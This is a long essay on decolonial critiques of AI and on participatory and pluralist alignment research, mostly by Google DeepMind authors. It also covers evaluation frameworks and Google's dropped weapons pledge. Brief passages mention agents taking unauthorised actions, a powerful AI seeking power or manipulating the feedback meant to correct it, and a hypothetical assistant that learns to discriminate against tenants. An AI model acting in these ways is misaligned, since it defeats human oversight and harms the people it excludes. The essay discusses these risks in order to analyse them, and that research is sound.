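Masakhane is an online community of more than 400 people in over 20 countries who work on language technology for Africa. One of its projects was on machine translation for languages that researchers had mostly ignored. Anyone could join, and people moved between supplying sentences, building models and judging translations. Members voted on the agendas of their meetings. They produced 46 benchmarks, or standard tests, for translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English.

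Birhane and colleagues admire the project but worry that a company with more computing power could use the shared data to build a commercial product, keep the profits, and become the recognised authority on African languages. The volunteers would then have done part of the company's work without pay.

Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, enough to build a speech recogniser. The Māori organisers then refused to share the recordings with companies, arguing that sharing them would let businesses with no connection to the language influence its future. They also drew up rules for controlling the data, under which Māori people must build any technology that uses the recordings and be the first to benefit from it.

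In his 2018 essay, Mohamed named open data among the ways to protect people's ownership of themselves. Four years later he co-wrote a paper in which the community with the most control kept its data closed. Keeping data closed means that fewer people can build tools for Māori speakers. It also works best for material that nobody else holds, because speakers of a language with millions of web pages cannot withdraw text that companies have already collected.

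The third case, the Data Cards Playbook, is a set of templates and group activities for documenting datasets. Participants can make a dataset clearer and more accurate, but the organisers give them fixed roles and tasks. Birhane and colleagues point out that better documentation would not stop someone from using the data in a vision system that targets refugees. Participants cannot use the templates to object to building the system at all.

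The paper does not measure what any of the three projects achieved. It argues that benefits such as confidence and new skills appear slowly, and that a cost-benefit analysis would miss them. This may be true, but without measurement a company can easily claim success. Outsiders can still check simple facts, such as who owns the data, who can veto a use of it, and who receives the money.

Birhane and colleagues also warn against letting participation replace democratic politics. Citizens have a right to decide how the state uses force, so even a well-run company workshop cannot authorise a policing system. The worst-off also tend not to attend workshops, since they may lack the time, literacy or contacts to do so.

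### Asking four communities for rules

Mohamed, Isaac and Gabriel next worked on *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a method for getting rules for chatbots from the public. The researchers recruited 44 fluent English speakers from four historically marginalised groups in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. They held eight focus groups by video between December 2022 and March 2023 and paid each participant $150.

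The procedure had four stages. In the first, experts on hateful speech towards each group listed typical themes, such as implying that Latino people are in the country illegally. The researchers gave them to a DeepMind language model, which wrote conversations in which a user tries to get a chatbot to say something offensive. The researchers then chose six to ten conversations for each session, looking for borderline cases and leaving out very toxic ones to protect the participants.

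In the second stage, participants rated each chatbot reply on a seven-point scale and explained their ratings. They then discussed the replies for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and rated them again. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a doctoral scholarship, and the chatbot replies that the engineer no longer counts as underprivileged after five years in industry. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted it could not tell and sent the user to someone who could.

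In the third stage, two of the researchers turned such comments into rules. For example, when a participant said that an answer seemed "judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental. They merged similar rules from different groups and ended up with 38. In the last stage, outside experts checked that the rules matched what the participants had said.

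Some rules came from all four groups, including rules to support facts with sources and to avoid assumptions about the user. Others reflected one group's experience. Latino participants did not want the chatbot to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour.

### How the rules differed from developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 rules with those that developers had written for three chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's own Sparrow. They sorted all the rules into ten categories and counted a rule more than once if it fitted several. These are the shares for seven of the categories:

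| What the rules ask for | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30% | 38% | 73% | 11% |
| Honesty about itself | 16% | 21% | 0% | 11% |
| Impartiality | 0% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
| Helpfulness | 5% | 17% | 7% | 19% |
| Factual accuracy | 2% | 8% | 7% | 11% |
| Respect for human rights | 11% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Deference to humanity's interests | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

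The participants' rules put more weight on impartial, well-supported answers and less on avoiding harm. An African American participant called the chatbot's account of unequal access to computers "partly correct" but said it left out the worse services that states provide to Black schools. Bergman and colleagues conjecture that people whose experiences others have often dismissed may be especially keen for a chatbot not to do the same.

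According to *Desired behaviors*, a study of how alignment researchers handle ethics, Anthropic researchers chose the criteria "helpful, honest, and harmless" because these were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what they wanted. OpenAI and DeepMind then adopted them with small changes.

But the table partly reflects what the researchers showed participants. People discussing borderline insults had little reason to mention chatbots that seek power, so the lack of a rule about this does not show that they were unconcerned. They also saw no very toxic replies, which may explain some of the shortage of rules against harm, much as sparing Sparrow's raters had left less data on stereotypes. The number of rules in a category is also a poor guide to its importance, since one strict rule against threats could matter more to people than five about tone.

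Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of conversations left gaps. They also say the process was not fully participatory, because participants did not use the chatbot themselves or propose rules, and not fully deliberative, because nobody asked the groups to reach agreement. By the standards of *Power to the People?*, this was a careful consultation in which participants received a fair wage and the chance to be heard, but no control over any model.

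Whoever applies the rules also has power. One STELA rule requires the chatbot to give several perspectives on political issues but to note clearly when one side has a much stronger factual basis, and a rater or an engineer has to decide when that is so. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes this problem for vague principles, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Applying such a principle requires a further moral decision, which shifts power over norms away from the public. If the public is asked to write precise rules instead, people's answers mix what they want with their guesses about what a rule would do. The STELA participants avoided this by judging actual replies, but the researchers then wrote the rules.

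No one knows whether rules from communities protect people better than rules from developers, and Bergman and colleagues leave this question to later research. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model, one on each set of rules, and having members of the four groups use both without knowing which is which.

### What an American study can say about the global South

*Decolonial AI* counted marginalised people in rich countries, such as the Black residents of New Orleans, among those affected by coloniality. On this broad view, African Americans who criticise a chatbot made by Google DeepMind are people on a periphery teaching a metropole, so STELA is directly relevant to the critique.

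The study by Bergman and colleagues provides much less evidence about people in poorer countries. The participants spoke fluent English, could join a video call and lived in the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based. Their rule about the phrase "illegal aliens" comes from an American debate about immigration. A Southeast Asian participant in the United States cannot speak for people in Manila or Jakarta. A company described in *Postcolonial Computing* made the mistake of assuming otherwise when it studied immigrant families in America to learn about national cultures. Bergman and colleagues do not claim that their participants speak for people in other countries, and say they chose the United States for practical reasons.

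They expect the method to transfer to other places more easily than the rules. Nothing in the four stages is specific to the United States, but each stage needs resources that vary from place to place. A team in Java, for instance, would need a model that writes convincing Javanese, a language in which developers have little labelled text. It would also need local experts on hateful speech and participants who could attend. The team might have to meet participants in person and start with a different topic, because insults may not be what worries participants most about chatbots.

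Even a successful study in Java would address only a chatbot's behaviour, while many of the harms described in *Decolonial AI* concern low pay, the ownership of data and the power to write international rules. The Māori speakers who kept their recordings addressed ownership directly, but a rule about polite answers would not change who owns the data.

### Three layers of safety evaluation

Good rules do not guarantee good effects, so a developer also has to test what a system does. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed a framework for such testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. All 13 of them, including Gabriel and Isaac, worked at Google DeepMind. They cite *Decolonial AI* among the works that had found a gap between technical tests and what safety requires.

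They took their central idea from safety engineering. Engineers used to check each part of a system separately and treat the sum of the checks as proof that the whole was safe. This suited closed industrial processes, but it fails when people and software interact freely, because an accident can happen even if every part works as intended. Weidinger and colleagues therefore divide tests of AI into three layers, each of which takes in more of the surroundings:

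| Layer | What researchers examine | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its data and its outputs | Standard tests, human ratings, attempts to provoke bad answers |
| Human interaction | What happens to people who use the system or see its output | Experiments, interviews, records of use |
| Systemic impact | Effects on institutions, the economy and the environment | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts |

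Researchers can work on all three layers at once. The framework also includes data labellers, whom the 2021 list of 21 risks left out. Weidinger and colleagues list exploitative labour among the harms to evaluate, and researchers can survey or interview labellers about the harmful text they read.

They then collected every evaluation they knew of by 10 October 2023 that had been applied to a generative system (one that produces text, images, audio or video). Most tested capability, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters covered only text, while four covered audio and none covered video. The researchers found hardly any tests for some kinds of harm, including threats to people's autonomy and damage to the economy or the environment.

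Even the best-covered subjects had gaps. Of the 83 evaluations the researchers found of how systems represent or insult groups of people, 17% dealt with links between two genders and various jobs, and few considered age, religion, disability or class. Some tests also measured the wrong thing. One well-known stereotype test counted harmless associations, such as the one between "Norwegian" and "salmon".

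Weidinger and colleagues admit that no evaluation is neutral, because someone has to choose which harm to measure and how much of it is acceptable. They want legitimate institutions or fair public deliberation to set the acceptable level. They also recognise that a test can burden the people it is meant to protect, for example by requiring them to reveal their sexual orientation, and that some communities may prefer not to be included.

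### False health information at each layer

The paper's worked example is misinformation in general. A hypothetical health case shows how much the later layers can add. Suppose a chatbot sometimes tells people that antibiotics cure flu, which is false because a virus causes flu and antibiotics act on bacteria.

At the capability layer, testers ask the chatbot many questions about flu and count the wrong answers. They might find that 2% of its answers are wrong in English and 10% in a language with less training text.

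At the human interaction layer, researchers study what people do with a wrong answer. Half of the people in each language group believe it. In the English-speaking country, pharmacists insist on a prescription, so only 10% of the believers get hold of antibiotics. In the other country, pharmacies sell them to anyone, and 60% of the believers take them. Let e be the share of wrong answers, b the share of people who believe them, and a the share of believers who take the drug. The share of conversations that lead to needless treatment is e × b × a:

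English: 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Other language: 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3%

The error rates differ by a factor of five, but the harm differs by a factor of 30. A company that tested only the model would badly underestimate the danger in the second country, because much of the difference in harm comes from how pharmacies work.

At the systemic layer, the harm reaches people who never used the chatbot. Bacteria become resistant when people use antibiotics widely, so other patients may catch infections that are harder to treat. Some people may also lose trust in a doctor who refuses them antibiotics. Researchers could track antibiotic sales and resistant infections, and survey people about their trust in clinics.

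### Whether anyone can measure systemic effects

One objection is that so many things affect a country's health that nobody could trace a change to one chatbot. Suppose people in the second country ask it 2 million questions about flu each year, and 3% of those questions lead to a needless course of antibiotics. That makes 60,000 needless courses. If pharmacies sell 20 million courses a year, the total rises by only 0.3%. A bad winter could change sales by 5%, so the effect would not be visible in national figures.

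Weidinger and colleagues concede that data on a whole society rarely prove what caused a change, and that they arrive after the harm has happened. Small effects are especially easy to miss. The researchers mention social media and teenage eating disorders, where people suspected a link long before they had evidence for it.

They reply that researchers can choose better methods. A company can release a system in stages and compare places that have it with places that do not. Economists can make similar comparisons when access differs for other reasons. One research team did this by comparing activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, across places with different access to an AI system. Forecasts based on similar technologies can give some warning before a release, and interviews can reveal how a harm comes about.

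Better methods would only partly solve the problem with the antibiotics. Suppose the company releases the chatbot in 50 of 100 similar districts, chosen at random, and sales in each district vary by about 5% for unrelated reasons. Average sales in the two halves would typically differ by about 1% by chance, three times the effect. Following individual people would work better. If 10% of people with flu take antibiotics without the chatbot and 13% do so with it, a trial with 2,000 people in each group would probably detect the difference. Unlike a test of the chatbot's errors, the trial would also count people who avoided antibiotics because the chatbot answered correctly. But it would not measure the spread of resistant bacteria to everyone else.

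The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust national totals, but a poor reason to test only the model. Weidinger and colleagues accept that testing will miss some harms. They want companies to keep monitoring systems after release, give people who are harmed a quick way to complain, and suspend a system when necessary.

They also propose that developers be mainly responsible for testing capabilities, companies that build products on the models for evaluating how people interact with them, and governments and other outsiders for evaluating systemic impact. Outsiders are more independent and often know more about health or the economy. But the developer usually holds the records of who used the chatbot and what it told them, so outsiders could not evaluate its systemic impact unless the developer shared these records or a law required it to.

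### What developers tested and published by 2025

Researchers still use the three layers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among human raters, restates them as a framework for evaluating safety. Developers' practice has been slower to change. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) reports that most safety evaluations still judged single answers to researcher-written prompts. Evaluations that involved people or longer conversations usually tested attacks on the system, which reveals little about how a chatbot affects someone who relies on it every day in good faith. DeepMind's pre-launch tests, as Shah described them in December 2025, also sound like capability tests.

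The best evidence on what developers publish comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues. They collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each on how much detail it gave about seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the labour behind data and moderation. A score of 0 meant it contained nothing on the subject, and 3 meant it gave enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation.

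Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of sources. The researchers searched for peer-reviewed work on each subject, so an outside study of bias would describe bias in detail, whereas a developer's report could score zero on every subject it left out. The choice of sources doesn't explain the decline in developers' reporting as easily. Their reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and their reporting on bias also declined. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest. Average scores recovered somewhat, from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, though the third-quarter figure covers only 11 models.

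Google had the highest average, 1.30, of the 16 developers in the paper's main comparison, but its reporting had become less detailed over time. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the labour of people who label data or moderate content, so the workers whom *Decolonial AI* described in 2020 were still mostly missing from developers' own accounts five years later. Outsiders had published almost nothing on this labour either, because they depend on companies to disclose whom they hire and on what terms. That dependence is the main weakness of leaving third parties to assess the wider effects of AI.

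Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. One said that bias was not a priority and that, "given the current political climate", the company played it down. The same person said that companies often run such evaluations only when they help to sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. Ten interviews are too few to represent the industry, but the answers are consistent with the decline in reporting.

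A company with a low score may still have run tests and kept the results private. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society that depend on how someone uses a model. Their figures therefore mostly concern the capability layer, where testing is easiest, and do not measure how often developers study human interaction or systemic impact.

At least one large developer has trained a model on rules from the public. *Community Models*, by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, describes an earlier project with Anthropic called Collective Constitutional AI. A representative sample of Americans deliberated on principles for AI, and the partners used the results to train a version of Claude. STELA's researchers, by contrast, produced a list of rules but did not train a model on it. A representative sample also differs from a group of historically marginalised people, because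 minorities make up only a small share of it.

Anthropic owned the model, so it could decide whether later versions would follow the same principles. CIP has since developed a way for any group to write principles for an open model, which people outside the company that made it can adapt. A group with its own copy can keep its rules without a company's permission, but it needs money and skilled people to run the model, and its members may still prefer a more capable product whose rules they did not help write.

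## Shared principles or local norms, 2024 to 2026

If a group writes its own rules for a chatbot, its neighbours or its own weaker members may be unable to accept some of them. In 2020 Gabriel looked for fair principles that everyone could endorse, while pluriversalists doubted that one standard could suit every society. From 2024 another team at Google DeepMind argued that developers should stop looking for shared values and teach AI systems to follow the norms of each setting. Meanwhile, Gabriel turned his approach into a theory of what developers owe to everyone a system affects.

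### What counts as appropriate

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) built a general theory on how appropriate behavior varies between settings. A joke that suits a comedy-writing program, for example, would be out of place in a customer-service chatbot. Isaac, who had co-written *Decolonial AI*, was one of the paper's 14 authors.

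The theory starts with sanctions, meaning anything people say or do to show approval or disapproval. A pattern of sanctioning is conventional if people repeat it because others did so before. When strangers throughout a large group conventionally reward a behaviour, or punish its opposite, that behaviour is a norm. People can state some norms as rules, such as laws and proverbs, but they follow others, such as how close to stand in conversation, without being able to put them into words. Nobody can change a norm among strangers by acting alone, whereas two friends can settle who pays for dinner.

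Leibo and colleagues suggest that people decide what is appropriate much as a language model writes, with the brain producing a likely continuation of what has happened so far. They defend this as a useful model without claiming that it describes what people are really like. If it is roughly right, a system trained on human writing has already absorbed many norms, including some that no engineer could write down.

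They therefore think much of the older work on alignment is out of date. In 2016, safety researchers described a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone, and expected designers to have trouble specifying such common sense. A language model can already predict that a phone is more likely to belong to somebody, and its operator can simply tell it to behave as a human cleaner would. But a system can correctly predict what people want and still not do it, as in Christiano's paperclip example. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, count agents that carry out unauthorised actions among the harms of recent models.

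Leibo and colleagues also object on political grounds. They think alignment researchers tend to imagine that society has a deep shared objective, perhaps a hidden one. In their view, societies contain disagreements that no argument will resolve, and hold together because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise keep disputes from escalating. Trying to align everyone may therefore mean that one group imposes its values on the rest. Any decision about a widely used AI system pleases some people and disappoints others, and Leibo and colleagues want those who are disappointed to remain engaged in society.

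### The assumption that reason converges

Five of the 14 authors and a new colleague, Sébastien Krier, developed the argument in *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025). Like Mohamed and colleagues in 2020, they stated that the opinions were their own, not their employer's. The paper's full title compares progress to sewing an ever-growing patchwork quilt. The image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who preferred it to the idea of moral progress as seeing some deep truth more clearly.

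Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would end up agreeing on one set of values. Their main example is a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted a powerful AI to do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. Yudkowsky illustrated it with a story about religious fundamentalists about to finish a superintelligent AI, who imagine an atheist building it instead. Each side comes to accept the other's arguments, and neither builds its own morality into the machine. Leibo and colleagues think this view treats disagreement as a mistake that better reasoning would correct, when people often disagree because their interests and ways of life conflict.

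Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom of convergence to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. Keeping the postulate gives the geometry of a flat plane, replacing it gives the geometry of a curved surface, and both systems are consistent. Similarly, researchers could work on AI safety with or without assuming convergence. The comparison is not fully justified, because mathematicians have proved that Euclid's postulate is independent of his others, while Leibo and colleagues only suspect that convergence is independent of the rest of AI safety.

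They also cite research in which disagreements persisted even when people had more education, information and time to think. This research makes the claim that people would agree under ideal conditions a poor basis for products that companies release to people as they are. It cannot refute the claim, because nobody has observed ideal conditions.

The argument is weaker when they extend it to facts. They mostly reject the distinction between fact and opinion because communities have different norms about what counts as good evidence. But they also distinguish disputes that better information might resolve from disputes between incompatible values. A chatbot that answers questions about antibiotics and flu needs that second distinction, because antibiotics do not cure flu even if communities differ about whose medical advice to trust.

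Gabriel did not rely on convergence when he looked for an overlapping consensus in 2020. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their view has more in common with his version of alignment than with the version based on a user's intent.

### Many assistants instead of one

A developer who cannot tell whether a user is in a library or a casino has to choose answers acceptable in the library. Leibo and colleagues blame this for the bland, corporate tone of many chatbots, which they say greater intelligence would not fix. They prefer many specialised systems and propose four design principles.

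Under contextual grounding, a system would receive information about its surroundings, such as the region, the local holidays and the social roles of the people present. Community customisation would let groups shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets. Under continual adaptation, a system would keep learning from approval and disapproval after its release. Polycentric governance would divide decisions among several overlapping authorities, from users and app developers to platforms and regulators. All of this could run on one general model. The company that made it would maintain basic safety guardrails, and other developers would adapt the model to their own settings.

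They apply the same reasoning to the fear that an advanced AI might seek power. They doubt that anyone can remove every drive for power from machines or people, and would rather strengthen institutions so that no person, company or AI can dominate the others. Because a powerful system might manipulate the feedback meant to correct it, they say designers should build decentralised feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, though this describes a goal more than a way to achieve it.

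They also argue that people worried about human extinction cannot avoid politics. Almost everyone opposes extinction in principle, but governments and companies disagree about who should bear the burden of any actual plan to prevent it, and each may hold back until the others join. Even after a plan starts, a company can save money by skipping the safety work and still benefit from everyone else's.

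### What developers owe to the people affected

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who also works at Google, criticise two common targets for alignment: the user's intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both are incomplete because several people with different interests may have a stake in what a system does. For example, a bank's chatbot might discuss a loan with a customer who could borrow more cheaply elsewhere. The formula leaves open whether the chatbot should be helpful to the bank or to the customer.

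Gabriel and Keeling also think that both targets have the wrong kind of justification. People affected by an AI system are owed reasons for how it operates, and in a pluralistic society they will not all share the developer's beliefs about what is good. Gabriel and Keeling would therefore start with fair processes for choosing principles and then align systems with the principles chosen. They expect these principles to vary with context, which puts them closer to Leibo's team than the dispute over alignment suggests.

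Their theory also avoids *Decolonial AI*'s focus on "human users", because the bank's customer has a claim whether or not she counts as the user.

### Varshney's decolonial alignment

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied decolonial thought to language model training more directly than the 2020 paper had. Colonial governments changed the beliefs and values of the people they ruled, and Varshney argued in *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024) that companies repeat this history when they train a model to follow one morality as if it were absolute. He proposed three kinds of openness: open models, openness to society, and openness to forms of knowledge that colonialism excluded. He drew on Hindu moral philosophy, particularly the idea of *viśeṣa-dharma*, or right and wrong that depends on context.

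Varshney and Leibo's team both oppose a single moral standard for AI. Varshney objects to who imposed the standard and how, while Leibo's team mainly argues that a uniform standard would serve people badly and provoke conflict. They also differ on who should control the guardrails. An open model lets a community change even these, while the 2025 quilt paper would leave them with the model's provider.

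### A town that will not rent to some of its people

An invented case shows how these approaches would handle a local norm that oppresses a minority. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 100 of whom belong to a hereditary group whose ancestors cleaned the streets. Landlords by custom do not rent homes in the centre to members of this group, and neighbours shun any landlord who does. The landlords' association adopts an AI assistant to answer enquiries from would-be tenants.

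The neighbours' shunning is a conventional pattern of sanctioning, so refusing these applicants is a norm in Leibo's sense. An assistant that had learned local behaviour would judge the refusal appropriate. In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues say that "appropriate" does not mean morally good, and mention slavery, which people once considered appropriate, and the unrewarding office tasks that fall mostly to women. So their theory can describe the town's custom without approving of it, but a designer still has to decide what the assistant should do.

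Some of their design principles could make things worse. Contextual grounding would give the assistant more information, such as surnames and addresses, that it could use to work out who belongs to the group. Leibo and colleagues want to protect such data, but they define privacy as the appropriate flow of information, and people in this town may think it appropriate for a landlord to know which family an applicant comes from.

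Continual adaptation has a similar problem. Suppose that 80% of the majority approve when the assistant turns such an applicant away, and that everyone else objects:

approve: 0.8 × 900 = 720

object: 0.2 × 900 + 100 = 280

If the assistant gives each person's reaction equal weight, it learns that 72% of the town approves and keeps refusing. The applicants' reactions are left out entirely if it learns only from the landlords who use it.

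Polycentric governance offers more protection because a national government could forbid the practice. Leibo and colleagues cite the American government's enforcement of school desegregation as a case where people obeyed a law they disliked because the state could make them. So they accept that outsiders may override a local norm by force. But their main aim, preventing conflict from escalating, does not explain why the government should side with the minority. The town's custom may have been stable for generations, and 100 poor people may be unable to disturb the peace.

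Leibo and colleagues could answer that they want people to flourish together, which requires more than peace, and that they count the alienation of the losers as a bad outcome. This is a better reason to intervene, but it does not tell a designer which losers have a just complaint, since landlords who lost the right to refuse would also feel alienated. Leibo and colleagues discuss a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and say that a robust society often has to manage such claims instead of simply rejecting them. The landlords could ask for the same tolerance, and designers would need some principle to decide whether the cases differ.

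Gabriel and Keeling give a clearer answer. The association would have to justify its assistant to the applicants, and it is hard to think of a reason for the custom that they could accept. The experiments by Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a veil of ignorance would probably lead to the same result, because someone who did not know her own group would face a one in ten chance of exclusion.

However, the town could also call a majority vote a fair process, and the vote would keep the custom. To rule this out, a process must treat everyone as an equal whatever the majority thinks, and the landlords reject that requirement. Leibo and colleagues would add that principles that look neutral always bring in a particular culture's morality. They may be right about where such principles come from, but the excluded families also belong to the town's culture, and they may have believed in equality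 long before any developer arrived.

The openness Varshney proposes could help either side. The landlords could adapt an open model to enforce the custom, while the excluded group could build an assistant that found willing landlords. An ethics of context risks supporting the custom, because Hindu tradition has often included caste duties among a person's particular duties. Openness to excluded knowledge favors the excluded group, whose view of the custom the town has refused to hear. The three kinds of openness do not by themselves decide which view should prevail.

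Mohamed and colleagues would also ask where the custom came from. Perhaps a colonial administration registered these families as street cleaners and barred them from the centre, and their neighbours later came to see this as tradition. An assistant that learned only present behaviour would miss this history. The exclusion would be just as hard to justify if it were ancient, but the history could show who owes these families compensation.

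### Power inside and outside a community

Both DeepMind approaches keep part of the decolonial concern with power. Leibo and colleagues consider concentrated power the fundamental risk from advanced AI and worry about one group imposing its values on another. But the authorities they name are users, app developers, platforms and regulators. The town's applicants are none of these, so they would have to rely on a regulator. The 2025 paper does not cite *Decolonial AI*, and it barely discusses how some communities became powerful enough to set terms for the rest. Its proposals address diversity much more specifically than this kind of inequality.

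Gabriel and Keeling come closer to addressing the 2020 question of who is empowered to choose a system's values, because they give everyone affected a claim on the people who build it. That claim is still weaker than the power to choose, since a company could decide by itself which reasons the applicants ought to accept and never speak to them.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests how people might enforce such a claim. It recommends focusing less on involving people in training AI and more on holding AI accountable to the people it makes decisions about. It models this accountability on that of an unelected public health official, whose decisions people can reasonably accept if elected bodies indirectly oversee the official and the official can give reasons that people can contest. In the town, a rejected applicant would learn why the assistant had turned her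 away and could appeal to someone with the authority to reverse the decision. Mohamed and colleagues had wanted a similar right to contest and reverse automated decisions but offered no procedure for it.

Most alignment research does not address these questions. Smart and colleagues started with 576 papers that cited four influential works on training AI with human feedback, and kept the 94 that dealt substantively with value alignment. Most of the 94 did not define values and used people's preferences instead. The researchers had not planned to check for a definition because they assumed that papers on value alignment would have one. They also had to add a question about whether anyone had consulted people, because many papers used language models in place of human judges.

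The method partly explains this result, since all four starting works are about learning from human preferences or feedback, and the papers that cite them were likely to rely on preferences too. It explains less well why so few of the papers define "value". That omission would matter in the town, where a record of preferences would show that most people liked the assistant's refusals, but not whether they believed in the custom or feared what the neighbours would say.

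Three of the six researchers work at Google or Google DeepMind, so criticism of alignment from inside the company has continued since 2020. The six report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because of the company's claim, which nobody had independently evaluated, that its training method was value-aligned.

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, asks who has the authority to say what a community's values mean. Researchers often respond to Western bias in AI with larger datasets or with algorithms that optimise for more diverse values. She thinks these responses keep the main assumption that engineers can read people's values from their behaviour and turn them into numbers. She compares this approach to German scientific forestry, which planted timber trees in regular rows and cleared away the undergrowth. Timber production rose,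 but the soil deteriorated and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease. Foresters noticed the damage only generations later.

She wants authority over interpretation to pass to the affected communities, which is a demand about power as well as diversity. She admits that anthropology, the source of her ideas, developed many of its concepts in the service of colonial administration. Her example of the Balinese cockfight shows why the demand is hard to carry out. An outsider sees men making foolish bets, while a closer observer learns that they bet for honour and out of loyalty to their allies, and that women may not take part. If a developer asked "the community" to explain the fights, the prominent men who attend might well answer for everyone. Handing over authority would therefore protect a minority only if its members could speak for themselves.

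### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed this promise on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI. They wanted democracies to lead, and companies and governments with shared values to work together on aims that included national security. Google's new principles still refer to human oversight, international law and human rights.

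Time magazine reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 people at DeepMind had signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. After Google removed the pledge, the president of the Alphabet Workers Union complained that it had not consulted its employees or the public. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a union, partly because of this decision. That July the US Department of Defense awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and similar contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

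People who live where AI weapons might be used are among those with the most at stake, as Mohamed and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Many of them have no vote in the democracies that Hassabis and Manyika want to lead AI development. Still, a person whose country faced invasion might want a democratic ally to have the best weapons, and Google's withdrawal of its pledge is not evidence that any of its systems has hurt anyone.

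The episode also shows a weakness in the quilt paper's plan. Leibo and colleagues would let communities adapt a model while its provider maintained the basic guardrails, but Google had set this limit for itself and could remove it without anyone else's agreement.

### Mohamed's proposals of 2026

Mohamed, now a director of research at Google DeepMind, gave Wits University's *3rd Annual Barry Dwolatzky Memorial Lecture* (2026) in Johannesburg on 16 September. He defined trust, his subject, as a willingness to rely on what one cannot see or check. According to Wits University's *Trust ís the technology* (2026), he described two possible futures for an engineering graduate in 2046. In one, she relies on sophisticated systems from elsewhere and has no real way to question whether they suit her country. In the other, local researchers develop AI with communities whose objections can change the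 work. People keep the power to make decisions in this second future, though the machines are not much better than in the first.

Mohamed said that no independent institution in Africa evaluates the AI systems in the continent's schools, clinics, courts and weather services. He proposed an institute that would test systems under local conditions and publish its findings. He thought it should be outside the companies that build AI because he works for one of them. He also wanted a national observatory to record where and when organisations deploy AI systems. He proposed a public-interest laboratory as well, arguing that people cannot evaluate what they cannot make.

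These proposals are more concrete than the three tactics of 2020. They also address a weakness in the earlier research on evaluation, which left the study of wider effects to outsiders who often lacked the necessary records. The observatory would at least tell them which clinic was using which system. The institute would still have to find funding that did not compromise its independence and persuade companies to let it examine their models. Even if it published a bad result, a government would not have to stop using the system.

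In an interview that Wits University published on 22 October, Mohamed said he was most worried by a feeling that people were on a "runaway train" and no longer had choices about AI. He wanted African countries to use foreign technology where it gave them an advantage, collaborate where they could, and "build where others are not going to build for us". A speech recogniser for a language with few speakers might be an example of the last.

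He also praised the "barefoot scientist", who leaves the laboratory to learn how people live in the communities science is supposed to serve. This is close to the reverse tutelage in *Decolonial AI*, although he does not use the word "decolonial" in the remarks Wits quotes. In 2018 he had already said he preferred plainer language. He told the interviewer that people could still choose which institutions to work in, which values to hold and what standards to expect of others.
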